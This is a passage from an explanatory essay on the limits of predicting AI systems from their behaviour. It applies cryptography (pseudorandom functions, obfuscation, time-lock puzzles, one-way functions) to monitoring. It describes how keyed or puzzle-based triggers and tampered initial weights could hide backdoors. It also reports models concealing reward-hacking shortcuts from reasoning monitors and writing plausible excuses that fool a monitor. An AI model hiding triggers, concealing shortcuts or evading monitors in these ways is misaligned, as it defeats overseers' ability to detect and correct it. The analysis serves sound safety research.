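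Each input contains the name of a leaf and some of the strings in the tree. Wherever the path from the root to that leaf turns left, the input includes the string at the right-hand child. The path to leaf 0101 goes left, right, left, right, so the input contains the strings at nodes 1 and 011. Anyone can compute leaves 0110 and 0111 from the string at 011, and leaves 1000 to 1111 from the string at 1. These are all the leaves to the right of 0101. The input doesn't help anyone compute leaf 0101 or the leaves to its left.

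So the leaves form a sequence that is easy to compute in one direction and infeasible in the other. Earlier sequences of this kind allowed only one step at a time in the easy direction. In Blum's sequence, the observer can skip an exponential number of leaves at once by following a short path down the tree.

A PAC learner needs these jumps because random examples usually lie very far apart. It stores the leftmost example with label 1, computes the correct label for any input further right, and outputs 0 for any input further left. It also outputs 0 if the strings in the input are not the genuine ones, which is correct by definition. With 461 examples, this rule has an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence.

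The adversary presents the leaves from right to left, so each new leaf lies to the left of everything the observer has seen, and its label looks random. For nearly every key, an efficient observer will make about 5,000 mistakes on the first 10,000 inputs. Membership queries do not help, because a useful query would have to be a genuine input from further left, and an observer who could produce one could also compute the labels it is failing to predict.

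With unlimited time, the observer could predict each answer by majority vote among all keys that fit the answers so far. Each mistake would rule out at least half of the remaining keys, so a 128-bit key would allow at most 128 mistakes.

Blum called the class very unnatural and knew of no natural one that behaved this way. The theorem still shows that high accuracy on a random test set need not carry over when someone steers the system towards new kinds of input. With automata, by contrast, an observer with membership queries can use each wrong prediction as one of Angluin's counterexamples, and so makes fewer than 1,000 mistakes on a 1,000-state automaton, whatever order the inputs come in.

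Unlimited computing time would remove the difficulty with formulas and Blum's class. But *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that even with unlimited computation, an observer cannot always infer from an agent's behaviour alone how it will act in a new situation, because different internal models of the world can fit the same behaviour.

### Reading the code

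An observer who has the code of a keyed function can read the key, unless someone has protected the program. With the key, the observer can compute every value as easily as the system can. The observer can also find triggers. For the agent that misbehaves when a keyed hash starts with 20 zeros, this means trying about a million made-up emails. Even without understanding the code, the observer could run a copy of the system.

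Obfuscation is meant to protect the key. Ideally, an obfuscated program would be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything an observer could efficiently compute from its code, they could also compute just by querying it. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; full version of a 2001 paper) proves that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

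An observer who has a program's code, however scrambled, can learn things that queries would not reveal. In the basic example, two programs share two secret strings, α and β. The vault program outputs β on the input α and 0 on every other input. The checking program takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. An observer who has code for both can feed the vault program to the checking program and get 1, whereas a dummy program that always outputs 0 would give 0. An observer who can only query the two programs would have to guess α to tell the vault program from the dummy, which is hopeless if α has 128 bits.

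Barak and colleagues then merge the two programs into one and extend the proof to circuits. If one-way functions exist, an observer can efficiently reconstruct the original source code of some functions from any program that computes them, though querying those functions reveals practically nothing about the code. Some pseudorandom functions pass every efficient black-box test for randomness, yet anyone with a program that computes one can extract its key. If factoring is hard, the impossibility result also covers threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers.

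This should only partly reassure developers. Barak and colleagues designed these functions to leak their secrets, and a system trying to hide a trigger could use a different function. The proof also doesn't rule out weaker forms of protection, such as indistinguishability obfuscation, which Christiano and colleagues used to defeat every efficient defender. So no obfuscator can hide every secret that queries would fail to reveal, but some secrets can probably stay hidden even from someone who reads all the code.

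### Seeing the steps

An observer who sees intermediate steps can sometimes predict a function that is unpredictable from its final outputs alone. Suppose the observer sees the values of a tree-based pseudorandom function and also the strings along each path below the root. An input that starts with 0 reveals the string in the root's left child, from which the observer can compute the whole left half of the tree. An input that starts with 1 does the same for the right half. Two examples, one from each half, are therefore enough to predict every value.

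*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* describes a 2025 result about a threshold unit that reads its own earlier outputs. The unit is hard to learn from final answers alone, but an observer who also sees the intermediate bits can learn it efficiently. Each intermediate bit is 1 exactly when a weighted sum of the bits before it is at least zero, so each one is an example for learning a halfspace. If the unit reads the last 100 bits and runs for 1,000 steps, one run gives 1,000 linear inequalities in the same 100 weights. Linear programming finds weights that satisfy the inequalities from all the runs, and the observer can then use them to carry out the computation itself.

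This works if all the steps come from a single reasoner. The same paper proves that learning can become hard again when two reasoners contribute, even if both are always correct and the observer knows who wrote each example.

The proof uses Regev's encryption, where decryption checks whether a secret weighted sum t is close to a whole number. One reasoner works by exclusion, going through the intervals that are far from whole numbers and noting for each whether t lies outside it. If t is 3.1, this reasoner writes "yes" every time. The other works by search, going through the intervals around the whole numbers and noting for each whether t lies inside it. If t is 3.4, this reasoner writes "no" every time.

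Now suppose the excluding reasoner supplies the steps when t is close to a whole number, and the searching reasoner supplies them otherwise. The steps are then either all "yes" or all "no", so the observer could have filled them in from the final answer. An efficient learner that succeeded with these steps would therefore also succeed without them, which would break the encryption. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are very hard even for quantum computers. A variant assumes instead that local generators exist.

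Labels showing which reasoner wrote each example matter more when the reasoners contribute at random. In the paper's other hardness result, several reasoners all work by search but list the intervals in different orders. If t is close to a whole number, exactly one note is "yes", and its position is random because the orders are mixed. The observer could again have produced the notes itself, but learning would be easy if it could pick out any one reasoner's examples.

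An observer that can ask for explanations can get around this. In each round, it picks a batch of inputs and gets the steps for all of them from a single reasoner, which may change between rounds. It learns a rough rule from the batch, then focuses on the inputs where that rule fails, and combines the rules by boosting. More accuracy takes more rounds, but the number of worked solutions needed from each reasoner stays the same.

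The paper is about collecting training data, but its first hardness proof is also relevant to monitoring. A system with two correct methods could compute the answer privately and then select which method to show. Every step it wrote out could be true, and the observer would still learn nothing beyond the answer.

### When the written reasoning is incomplete

A language model's written reasoning can also omit important information. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the beginning of the run and 36.4% at the end. Terms related to shortcuts became 61%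 rarer, although features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts became 26% more common.

The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from the report in which Google compares this run with a similar one where the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In the second run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the first.

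Hiding its reasoning may make a model less capable. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that, when it has a motive, the released model can often evade monitors that read its reasoning, but that it then does worse on hard tasks. A model that needs written steps to solve a problem is less free to omit them.

Training can also make models more open. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, first trained models to acknowledge when a hint in the prompt had influenced them. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, to reward the models for following misleading hints. The models still exploited the hints afterwards, but an observer could usually see it, because only 6% of responses exploited a hint without saying so, compared with 88% for models that had skipped the first stage.

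Extra information may hurt a real monitor, although in theory it cannot, because an observer can ignore what it doesn't need. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, looked for violations by another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain why the monitor missed more when it saw the reasoning. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses that the monitor accepted. The theorems about intermediate steps do not cover this case, since they assume that the steps are the ones that produced the answer.

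### Watching the training

In the definition Angluin and Kharitonov use, a key generator is an algorithm that takes a size n and some random bits and outputs a public key and a secret key. An observer who saw those random bits could run the generator again and get the same secret key. The hardness proofs would then no longer apply, because they assume the key is random from the observer's point of view.

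Developers who train their own models are close to this position. They have the training data, the code and the saved versions of the model, and they can record the random seeds. If they also make the computation exactly repeatable, they can replay the whole run. Any key that training created would then appear somewhere in the replay. The developers might not recognise it among billions of changing weights, but that obstacle would not be cryptographic.

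A bank that buys a classifier from an outside company has a harder task, even if the company hands over a complete log of the training. In one of the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser et al. describe, the company tampers with the network's random initial weights. The tampered weights look as random as untampered ones, so an auditor who checked every later step of the training would find nothing wrong. To rule out tampering, the auditor would have to see how the company drew the initial weights or, better, supply the random numbers herself.

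Some triggers depend on secrets that training does not create, such as the factors of RSA-2048 or an accomplice's private signing key. A perfect record of training would not reveal these secrets, but it could still show when the model acquired the condition that depends on them.

Knowing how a model was trained also helps an observer interpret its ordinary behaviour. In Google's accidental experiment, an observer who saw only the written reasoning would have noticed fewer mentions of shortcuts over time and might have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. Knowing that the penalty covered the reasoning would have given them a reason to doubt that conclusion.

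Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure such effects. It breaks down changes in how often a model shows a trait during reinforcement learning by the training pressures that cause them. Developers could use this to find and change the part of training that makes a bad trait more common, instead of penalizing the resulting behavior. But they first have to measure how often the trait occurs. If a model misbehaves only on a trigger that never comes up in training, the measured rate stays at zero.

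## A secret key or greater computing power

An observer may fail to predict a result because it lacks information or because it cannot process the information in time. *Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) illustrates the difference with a coin toss. While Alice's coin is spinning in the air, Bob has to guess how it will land. The coin's motion already determines the result, but he cannot see that motion precisely enough to use it. Accurate instruments alone would not help, because he could not analyse their readings before the coin landed. If he connected the instruments to a powerful computer, he might guess correctly more often.

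An AI system could be unpredictable because it holds a secret or because it has more computing power than the observer. The phrase "more capable system" suggests greater computing power, but the theorems about unpredictable functions depend on a secret.

### A weak system with a key

For a pseudorandom function with an n-bit key and n-bit inputs, the tree construction runs a generator n times per value, so if the generator needs about n steps, each value takes about n² steps. The security proof covers observers with any polynomial running time, so an observer that takes n^10 steps fails too. For n = 128, the system takes 16,384 steps and this observer takes 2^70, or about 10^21. If the observer spent all its steps trying keys, it would test 2^56 of the 2^128 keys, or about one in 5 × 10^21.

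The designer fixes the function first, and the observer can then choose a running time much longer than the system's. Goldreich gives the example of an observer whose running time is the cube of the generator's. The designer can use a longer key against a stronger observer. Doubling the key length n from 128 to 256 bits makes the system four times slower and gives an observer limited to n^10 steps 1,024 times as many, but it multiplies the number of keys by 2^128. Short keys would not be safe from this observer, because n^10 steps are enough to try every 43-bit key, though not every 44-bit key.

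The chip in a bank card can compute a function that a whole data centre cannot predict. The data centre lacks only the chip's 128-bit key, and with it could compute any value in the same 16,384 steps. Similarly, a small AI model with a secret key could make decisions that a far larger monitor cannot predict from inputs and outputs. Greater intelligence or better hardware would not help the monitor unless it found a weakness in the function. But the theorems do not apply to a system that has no secret, so they give no reason to think that a system becomes unpredictable just by becoming more capable.

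### Predicting a system by running it

Now suppose that nothing is secret, so the observer has the system's code and weights, the input and any random numbers the system will use. If the observer also has as much computing power as the system, it can run a copy and read off the output. This works even if the system computes a pseudorandom function, because the copy contains the key.

A copy predicts the response only to an input that the observer already has, so it doesn't help to find triggers. Running a copy also takes as long as running the system. A developer could hold back the original until the copy finishes, but a ten-hour task would then take twenty hours, and the computing bill would double. An observer with fewer resources or less time would need a prediction method that takes less computation, if one exists.

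In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) treat prediction as finding a machine's result faster than the machine does. Some computations have an obvious shortcut. For example, a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes a million steps, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 500,000,500,000 almost at once. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most systems have no such shortcut, and he calls such systems computationally irreducible.

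Mathematicians can prove, without unproved assumptions, that some functions have no large shortcut. The time hierarchy theorem, first proved by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965, shows that more time lets a machine solve more problems. Zwirn and Delahaye give the example of functions that can be computed in about n² log² n steps but not in about n².

The proof builds a system that contradicts any program used to predict it. The system takes the text of a program, runs the program on that same text for a limited number of steps, and outputs the opposite of the program's answer. Any program that finishes within the limit is therefore wrong about what the system outputs when given that program's text. The system needs somewhat more time than the programs it contradicts, because simulating a program is slower than running it directly.

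This result is weaker than pseudorandomness in two ways. First, the guaranteed gap is small. For inputs of a million bits, log₂² n is only about 400, so hardware a few hundred times faster could close the gap, ignoring constant factors. Second, the theorem only guarantees that every fast program makes some mistakes. A program might be right on 99.9% of inputs, whereas no efficient observer can predict a pseudorandom function with one-bit outputs noticeably better than chance.

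The theorem also does not apply to a single input considered alone. As Zwirn and Delahaye point out, the fastest program for one fixed input just prints the stored answer. Unpredictability in this sense is a property of a function over infinitely many inputs.

Zwirn and Delahaye also show that no universal machine, meaning one that can run any program, can be sped up by more than a factor of about log² n. An observer therefore cannot have one method that predicts every program much faster than running it. To save much time, the observer has to use something particular about the system it is predicting.

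Predicting one feature of the output may also be enough. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the school method takes about a million single-digit multiplications, but finding the last digit of the result takes only one. Similarly, to predict whether an AI agent will delete a file, a monitor doesn't need to predict every word the agent will write. There might be a faster way to predict the deletion even if there is none for the full output.

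### Work that more computers cannot speed up

An observer with many computers could run a copy faster if the work can be divided among them. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, looked for a computation that cannot be divided. They wanted to encrypt a message, such as a sealed auction bid or a diary meant to stay private for fifty years, so that nobody could read it until a chosen time had passed.

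Encrypting the message with a short key and throwing the key away does not work well. If a computer can try a million keys per second, searching two trillion keys takes about 12 days on average. But 1,000 such computers splitting the keys between them take about 17 minutes on average, and a lucky solver may find the key in the first second.

Rivest and colleagues use repeated squaring instead. The maker of the puzzle multiplies two large secret primes p and q to get n, picks a number a, and chooses the number of squarings, t, that the solver should need. The solution is a^(2^t) modulo n, which the maker uses to mask the key to the message. The maker publishes n, a and t along with the encrypted message and the masked key, and erases p and q.

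Take n = 77, a = 2 and t = 10. A solver who doesn't know the factors squares ten times, starting from 2, and gets

4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16.

The maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11 and can therefore compute (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60. Exponents that differ by a multiple of 60 give the same result here, so the maker can replace 2^10 = 1,024 by its remainder after division by 60, which is 4. The solution is then 2^4 = 16, which takes only two squarings. With t = 1,000,000, the exponent's remainder would be 16, and the maker would find the solution, 9, in four squarings.

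In this small example, the solver would soon notice that the numbers repeat. If p and q are large random primes, the cycle is almost certainly too long to help. Finding (p − 1)(q − 1) from n is as hard as factoring n, and for large primes, factoring takes far longer than doing the squarings. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so a thousand computers are hardly better than one, though they can share a little of the work within each squaring.

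Nobody has proved that this computation has no parallel shortcut. Freitag and Komargodski (2023), in *The Cost of Statistical Security in Proofs for Repeated Squaring*, state the assumption that computing the solution, or even checking a proposed one, takes as much parallel time as doing all the squarings. *Optimization Modulo Integer Linear-Exponential Programs* (2025) describes the assumption as well established.

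In 1999 Rivest set a public puzzle with a 2,048-bit n and about 80 trillion squarings, meant to last 35 years. According to Rivest's *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, a computer at the time could do around 3,000 such squarings per second. At that speed, someone who knew the factors of n could finish in less than a second, with about 2,100 squarings, while anyone else would need about 840 years. Rivest expected computers to become about 65 times faster over the 35 years, which brought the estimate down to 35 years.

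Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle in 2019 after a little over three years of computing on an ordinary desktop processor. A second team solved it in two months with a new squaring algorithm and specially programmed hardware. In MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest says that nobody has found a way around the 80 trillion squarings, but that each squaring now takes far fewer resources than he predicted. Fabrot's computer did nearly 800,000 squarings per second, and the other team's hardware did about 15 million.

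So the assumption held, but the time estimate was off by 15 years. In 1996, Rivest and colleagues expected large intelligence organisations to have hardware only slightly faster than what consumers could buy. But the specialised hardware of 2019 was about 20 times as fast as Fabrot's desktop computer, enough to cut a three-year delay to two months.

The maker's huge lead over the solver comes from knowing the secret factors. Without them, a system would have to do the squarings one after another, and it could get ahead of an observer only by starting earlier or using a faster processor. An observer who copied the system's memory along with its code would also gain any head start the system had.

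A sequential computation without a secret is easy to build by applying a hash function to a text, applying it again to the result, and continuing for a trillion rounds, but the maker has no shortcut either. *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (Ananth and Lin, 2026) cites a general result by Mohammad Mahmoody, Tal Moran and Salil Vadhan. If the maker of a puzzle uses an idealised hash function q times and no other source of difficulty, a solver with enough parallel computers needs only on the order of q rounds. For solving to take much longer than making the puzzle, the maker therefore needs a problem with more structure, such as factoring or certain lattice problems. This limit applies to puzzles made of ordinary data, but Ananth and Lin avoid it with puzzles that are themselves quantum states, which a solver cannot copy and distribute to many computers.

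Christiano's RSA-2048 example could also be built on a time-lock puzzle. Suppose someone who knows the factors of the puzzle's modulus n builds a model that misbehaves when its input contains the solution, which takes two years of repeated squaring to find without the factors. The model can recognise the solution by comparing its hash with a stored one. If the puzzle's hardness assumption holds and no faster hardware appears, testers who start on the puzzle when they receive the model cannot produce the trigger within a year, no matter how many computers they use. Anyone who runs a single computer on the puzzle for two years can produce it.

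### Polynomial and exponential gaps

The protection a gap in computing power gives depends on how fast the gap grows with the problem size n, measured in bits. If predicting a system takes n³ steps, an observer with 1,000 times as much computing power can handle an n ten times larger. If it takes 2^n steps, the same increase adds only about ten bits to n.

In 1974, Ralph Merkle devised a way for two people to agree on a secret key. The method relies on a polynomial gap between their work and an eavesdropper's. Alice prepares a million puzzles, each of which takes a million steps to solve and contains a number and a key. Bob solves one at random and publicly announces its number, and they both use the key from that puzzle. Eve, the eavesdropper, doesn't know which puzzle has that number, so she has to solve half a million of them on average. This takes her about 500 billion steps, compared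 with about a million each for Alice and Bob. But with 500,000 computers, she can finish about as quickly as Bob.

A polynomial gap can also depend on the type of machine. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, stores its data on a tape. Zwirn and Delahaye note that a one-tape machine needs on the order of l² steps to check whether a text of l letters reads the same backwards, while a two-tape machine needs only on the order of l. Extra tapes can at best reduce the number of steps to roughly its square root, so they cannot close an exponential gap. To establish exact polynomial gaps, researchers usually have to assume conjectures about exact running times, and *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) refuted two of the best known.

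Goldreich describes generators whose output looks random to an observer because they use more computing power than the observer has. They replace the coin tosses in a randomised algorithm, which is the observer in this case. The algorithm's running time is known in advance, so the generator may take longer. A generator with a k-bit seed may even take about 2^k steps, which is about a billion for k = 30. An observer that could run for about a billion billion steps could try all the seeds and recognise the output. In general, the observer needs only about the square of the generator's running time. By contrast, with a 128-bit secret key and a function that takes 16,384 steps to compute, squaring the system's running time would give the observer only 2^28 steps, enough to try 16,384 of the 2^128 possible keys.

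In a time-lock puzzle, the solver must perform t squarings one after another, while the maker's work grows only with the number of digits of t. Doubling t doubles the solver's time but adds only one squaring to the maker's work. This gap is exponential, but the solver still finishes in polynomial time if t is at most polynomial. By the standard of the theorems about learning, the puzzle is therefore solvable, and it defeats only observers who need the answer sooner.

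A filter that screens every prompt before an AI model reads it has less computing power than the model, because users will not wait long and developers want the filter to be much cheaper to run. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove under cryptographic assumptions that there are language models for which no weaker filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their proof does not show that any deployed model is of this kind.

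## Whether the hardness assumptions hold

A secret key protects a system from prediction only if certain unproved assumptions are true. The weakest, that one-way functions exist, is necessary for this protection. If one-way functions did not exist, an efficient observer could predict almost any system that an efficient process had produced, as accurately as the system's randomness allowed. Nearly all encryption would also be broken.

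### Turning an unpredictable function into a cipher

Kearns and Valiant used encryption to build functions that are hard to learn. In 1993, Blum, Furst and colleagues did the reverse in *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems*, building encryption from functions that are hard to learn. Suppose Alice and Bob share a function f whose outputs nobody else can predict even slightly better than a coin toss. To send a bit, Alice tries random inputs until f outputs that bit, then sends Bob the input. Bob applies f to it to recover the bit. Alice needs about two tries per bit, because f outputs 0 and 1 about equally often. If one output were much more common, anyone could predict f better than a coin toss by always guessing that output.

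An eavesdropper who guessed Alice's bits noticeably better than chance would be predicting f on random inputs. Having Alice encrypt messages the eavesdropper chooses doesn't help, because it only yields more random examples of f. If f is also hard to predict for observers who can make membership queries, the cipher is secure even against someone who can have chosen ciphertexts decrypted.

The same function gives a pseudorandom generator. The seed is a description of f and a list of random inputs, and the output is those inputs followed by the values of f on them. If f takes 1,000 bits to describe and there are 2,000 inputs of 128 bits, the generator stretches 257,000 bits into 258,000. The inputs are already random, so a test that distinguishes the output from random bits must detect something about the values. The hybrid argument turns any such test into a predictor for f.

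Blum and colleagues construct a one-way function from an even weaker assumption, that no efficient observer can push its error on f below one over some fixed polynomial. Their function takes a description of f and some inputs, and returns those inputs with f's values on them. Anyone who inverts it obtains a function that fits all the values, and by the counting argument such a function will usually predict new values well.

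### Hard on average

These constructions require f to be hard to predict when an efficient process picks it at random. A class can be hard to PAC-learn without meeting this condition, because a PAC learner must succeed on every function in the class. Blum and colleagues describe a hypothetical algorithm for ORs of at most n² conjunctions that always succeeds when n is even and fails on a few functions when n is odd. It would break a cipher based on this class at every even key length and almost always at odd ones, even though it isn't a PAC learner.

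They therefore let one efficient process draw f and another draw the inputs, and average the observer's success over both. One-way functions exist exactly when some pair of such processes leaves every efficient observer with only a negligible advantage over a coin toss. If one-way functions exist, pseudorandom functions provide such a pair, and the generator above proves the converse.

Small circuits could be hard to PAC-learn even if no one-way functions exist. Some circuits would then be unpredictable, but no efficient process could reliably produce them. This matters little for AI systems, because training draws a model at random. If training runs in polynomial time, the average-case results apply to the models it produces, although those results allow the observer to fail on a small share of training runs.

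### Prediction in a world without one-way functions

Impagliazzo and Levin suggested in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (1990) that a single efficient algorithm could predict all efficiently generated data if one-way functions did not exist. They left out the details, which Hirahara and Nanashima worked out in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (2023).

The algorithm adapts an idea that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, in which a computer runs a program whose bits come from coin tosses. To predict how a sequence continues, we take all the programs whose output starts with the part we have seen, and look at what they output next. Short programs carry more weight because coin tosses produce them more often. Solomonoff set no limit on running time, so nobody can carry out his method exactly. If we limited the programs to t steps, we could try them all, but that would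 take exponential time.

If there are no one-way functions, we can predict what comes next in the data by inverting a function that takes a program and returns the first part of its output. This function is easy to compute, since we only have to run the program, so by assumption it is also easy to invert. Given the data so far, the inverter finds a program that would have produced them. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby showed that the inverter can even pick almost uniformly among all such programs. Running the chosen program further gives a sample of what comes next, with nearly the right probabilities.

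To see why the prediction is good, suppose a program of d bits generates the data. A random program starts with those d bits with probability 2^(−d), so the predictor gives every possible sequence at least about 2^(−d) times its true probability. Its total log loss over the whole sequence is therefore at most about d bits more than that of someone who knows the source. For d = 1,000 and a million observations, that averages at most about 0.001 bits per observation. The predicted probability of any event is then within about six percentage points of the true one on at least 90% of the observations, leaving aside constant factors.

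This would defeat a secret key. Suppose the program for a keyed function, including the key, takes 1,000 bits. Each time the predictor favours the wrong output, it incurs a loss of at least one bit, so its ideal form makes only about 1,000 mistakes on average, however many inputs follow. Hirahara and Nanashima also cover systems with a hidden memory that changes after every output, as an AI agent's memory might.

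A monitor would have to draw many samples from the algorithm and output the majority, rather than rely on a single sample. If a system outputs 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, a single sample matches its output with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 5/9. The majority of many samples matches it with probability 2/3, which is the best possible.

### Conditions and gaps

Hirahara and Nanashima prove that universal prediction is possible exactly when there are no infinitely-often one-way functions. Such a function must be hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths but may be easy to invert for the others. If functions are secure only at some lengths, prediction works at some sizes and fails at others.

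They prove that several other tasks are equivalent to universal prediction, including predicting random small circuits slightly better than chance on uniformly random inputs with the help of membership queries. If observers could do even that, they could predict nearly optimally from data they had no part in choosing. So for small circuits in general, and on average, queries don't affect whether efficient prediction is possible.

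The predictor's running time depends on the secret's computational depth, which is roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe the secret if the program that prints it has to be fast. A process that runs for t steps produces a string whose depth exceeds log₂ t + k with probability at most about 2^(−k). Secrets from efficient processes are therefore almost always shallow, and the predictor runs in time polynomial in t on them. That could still be far too slow in practice, since even t² is 10^50 for a training run of 10^25 operations.

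The predictor works for every efficiently generated source under a stronger assumption. Hirahara and Nanashima assume in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* that an efficient algorithm can estimate, for any string, the length of the shortest fast program that prints it. Liu and Pass proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) that one-way functions exist if computing this length is even mildly hard on random strings. The two results differ in whether the estimate has to be right for all strings or only for most.

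An observer may also know the program that generates a system's examples, as Eve does when she has the public encryption program. Goldberg and colleagues call this white-box learning. The program may pick a random number r and compute both the input and its label from r. To label a given input, the observer then has to find an r that produces it, which means inverting part of the program. Observers can predict optimally in every such case exactly when auxiliary-input one-way functions do not exist. These are a weaker kind of one-way function, whose hardness may depend on a public string that nobody knows how to generate.

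Nobody knows whether one-way functions must exist if NP problems are hard on typical inputs. A world where NP is hard in this sense but one-way functions don't exist is called Pessiland. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) reduce the question to a small difference in how accurately one can estimate the length of the shortest program that agrees with most of a set of labelled examples. Let ℓ be the amount of extra information needed to sample the examples. NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard on average to estimate this length within a factor slightly smaller than ℓ, and one-way functions exist exactly when it is hard to estimate it within a factor that is a constant multiple of ℓ. Proving that the first kind of hardness implies the second would rule out Pessiland, but they think this will take new ideas because their method has practically reached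 its limit.

Quantum computers add an exception. Chen, Morimae and Yamakawa (2026) note in *Quantum Pessiland* that quantum cryptography can exist even if one-way functions do not. For data from quantum sources, *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) rules out efficient universal prediction if one-way puzzles exist. A quantum computer can generate these puzzles together with their solutions but cannot solve them efficiently. This exception does not apply to AI systems that run on ordinary computers.

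### What a simulator of the inputs adds

Monitors often know more about a system's users than about the system itself. They may be able to generate realistic customer emails without knowing how the system will respond. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much this ability helps a predictor. The predictor receives T inputs one at a time and predicts each input's label before learning the correct one. The inputs may depend on one another in any way. The predictor can also draw N complete sample sequences from a simulator, a program that imitates the process behind the inputs but provides no labels.

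Regret is the number of mistakes the predictor makes beyond those of the best function in a given class. The labels must follow a function that someone fixed in advance, so the system cannot adapt to the predictions. If that function belongs to the class, the regret is simply the number of mistakes. For a class of VC dimension d, its expected value is at most a constant times

d log T + dT/N + dK + KT / log(1 + N/T),

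where K (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the simulator is from the true process. Take d = 10, T = 10,000, N = 1,000,000 and a perfect simulator, for which K = 0. The bound is then about 133 mistakes, up to the constant. An error of one bit over the whole sequence, K = 1, adds about 1,500.

Without a simulator, a predictor can make endless mistakes even on simple rules of the form "output 1 if x is at least t". Somebody who controls the inputs can always present the number halfway between the largest input known to give 0 and the smallest known to give 1, for which either output is still possible.

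The predictor doesn't need to know which process generates the inputs. Voitovych and colleagues construct a universal simulator that imitates all processes up to a given polynomial running time at once. Using this simulator, a single algorithm can predict with an error rate that shrinks towards zero. But the algorithm's running time is on the order of T^d, and it relies on a subroutine that finds a function in the class that fits given labels. For circuits of 1,000 gates, d could be in the thousands, and if one-way functions exist, no efficient subroutine can find such a function for small circuits in general.

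A conditional simulator, which can continue a sequence from any beginning, removes the first obstacle. The predictor then needs only polynomially many steps and calls to the subroutine, and its regret is at most on the order of √(dT(1 + K)), or about 316 in the example with a perfect simulator. The method works even when no function in the class fits all the labels. But continuing the universal simulator from the inputs seen so far amounts to universal prediction, so no efficient observer can do it if one-way functions exist.

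Some kinds of input may be easy to continue. Voitovych and colleagues show this for some physical processes, and a language model could perhaps do the same for messages from a chatbot's users. But the subroutine still has to find a function that matches the system's behaviour, and a good model of the users doesn't make that easier.

### Factoring

Of the specific assumptions, the hardness of factoring is the most vulnerable, because Peter Shor found an efficient quantum algorithm for factoring in 1994. To factor 77 with his method, we take powers of 2 modulo 77. They first return to 1 at 2^30, so their period is 30. Halfway there, 2^15 is 43 modulo 77. Since 43² leaves remainder 1, 77 divides 43² − 1 = 42 × 44. The number 42 shares the factor 7 with 77, and 44 shares the factor 11. If the halfway value gives no factor, we start again with another number in place of 2. An ordinary computer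 can do every step easily except finding the period, which takes too long when the number to be factored has hundreds of digits. A quantum computer can find the period efficiently.

No publicly known quantum computer is large enough to factor the RSA keys in ordinary use. On ordinary computers, the best published factoring method, the number field sieve, takes time roughly exponential in the cube root of the key's length. Aaronson has passed on rumours of a faster method, but they remain unconfirmed.

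The assumption concerns how the work of breaking keys grows as they get longer, so an attack on keys of one length, or on the way some program uses RSA, does not refute it. If someone broke every 1,024-bit key with an attack that scaled poorly, a system could switch to longer keys. But a polynomial-time factoring method would invalidate the hardness proofs that rest on factoring, and testers could compute the factors of RSA-2048 and enter them into Christiano's model. The tree construction and the black-box backdoors would still work, because they can use any one-way function.

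### Noisy parities

One alternative to factoring is the parity problem with noise, in which the observer must find a secret set of input bits when a fixed share of the labels is wrong. Blum and colleagues build a simple generator from it. The seed encodes the secret set, a list of random inputs and a pattern of errors, and the output is the inputs with their noisy labels. The output is longer than the seed because an error pattern with 10% of the labels wrong can be compressed to about 47% of its length. With a 100-bit secret and 1,000 inputs, the seed has about 100,569 bits and the output has 101,000.

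For this problem, a worst-case secret set is no harder to learn than an average one. Suppose an algorithm works for typical secret sets, and we want to use it on a particular one. We pick a second set at random and flip each label for which the second set's parity is 1. The new labels correspond to a uniformly random secret set, so the algorithm can predict them. We then undo the flips in its answers to get predictions for the original set.

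A weak predictor is also enough to recover the secret. We replace one input bit with a coin toss in every example, and if the predictor no longer beats chance, that bit is in the secret set. In 1993, Blum and colleagues could cite the long-standing failure to decode random linear codes, a closely related problem, as evidence that finding the secret is hard. The best method found since then takes about 2^(n/log n) steps, or around 2^100 for n = 1,000 if we ignore the constant in the exponent. Nobody has published an efficient quantum algorithm for finding the secret.

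### Lattices and obfuscation

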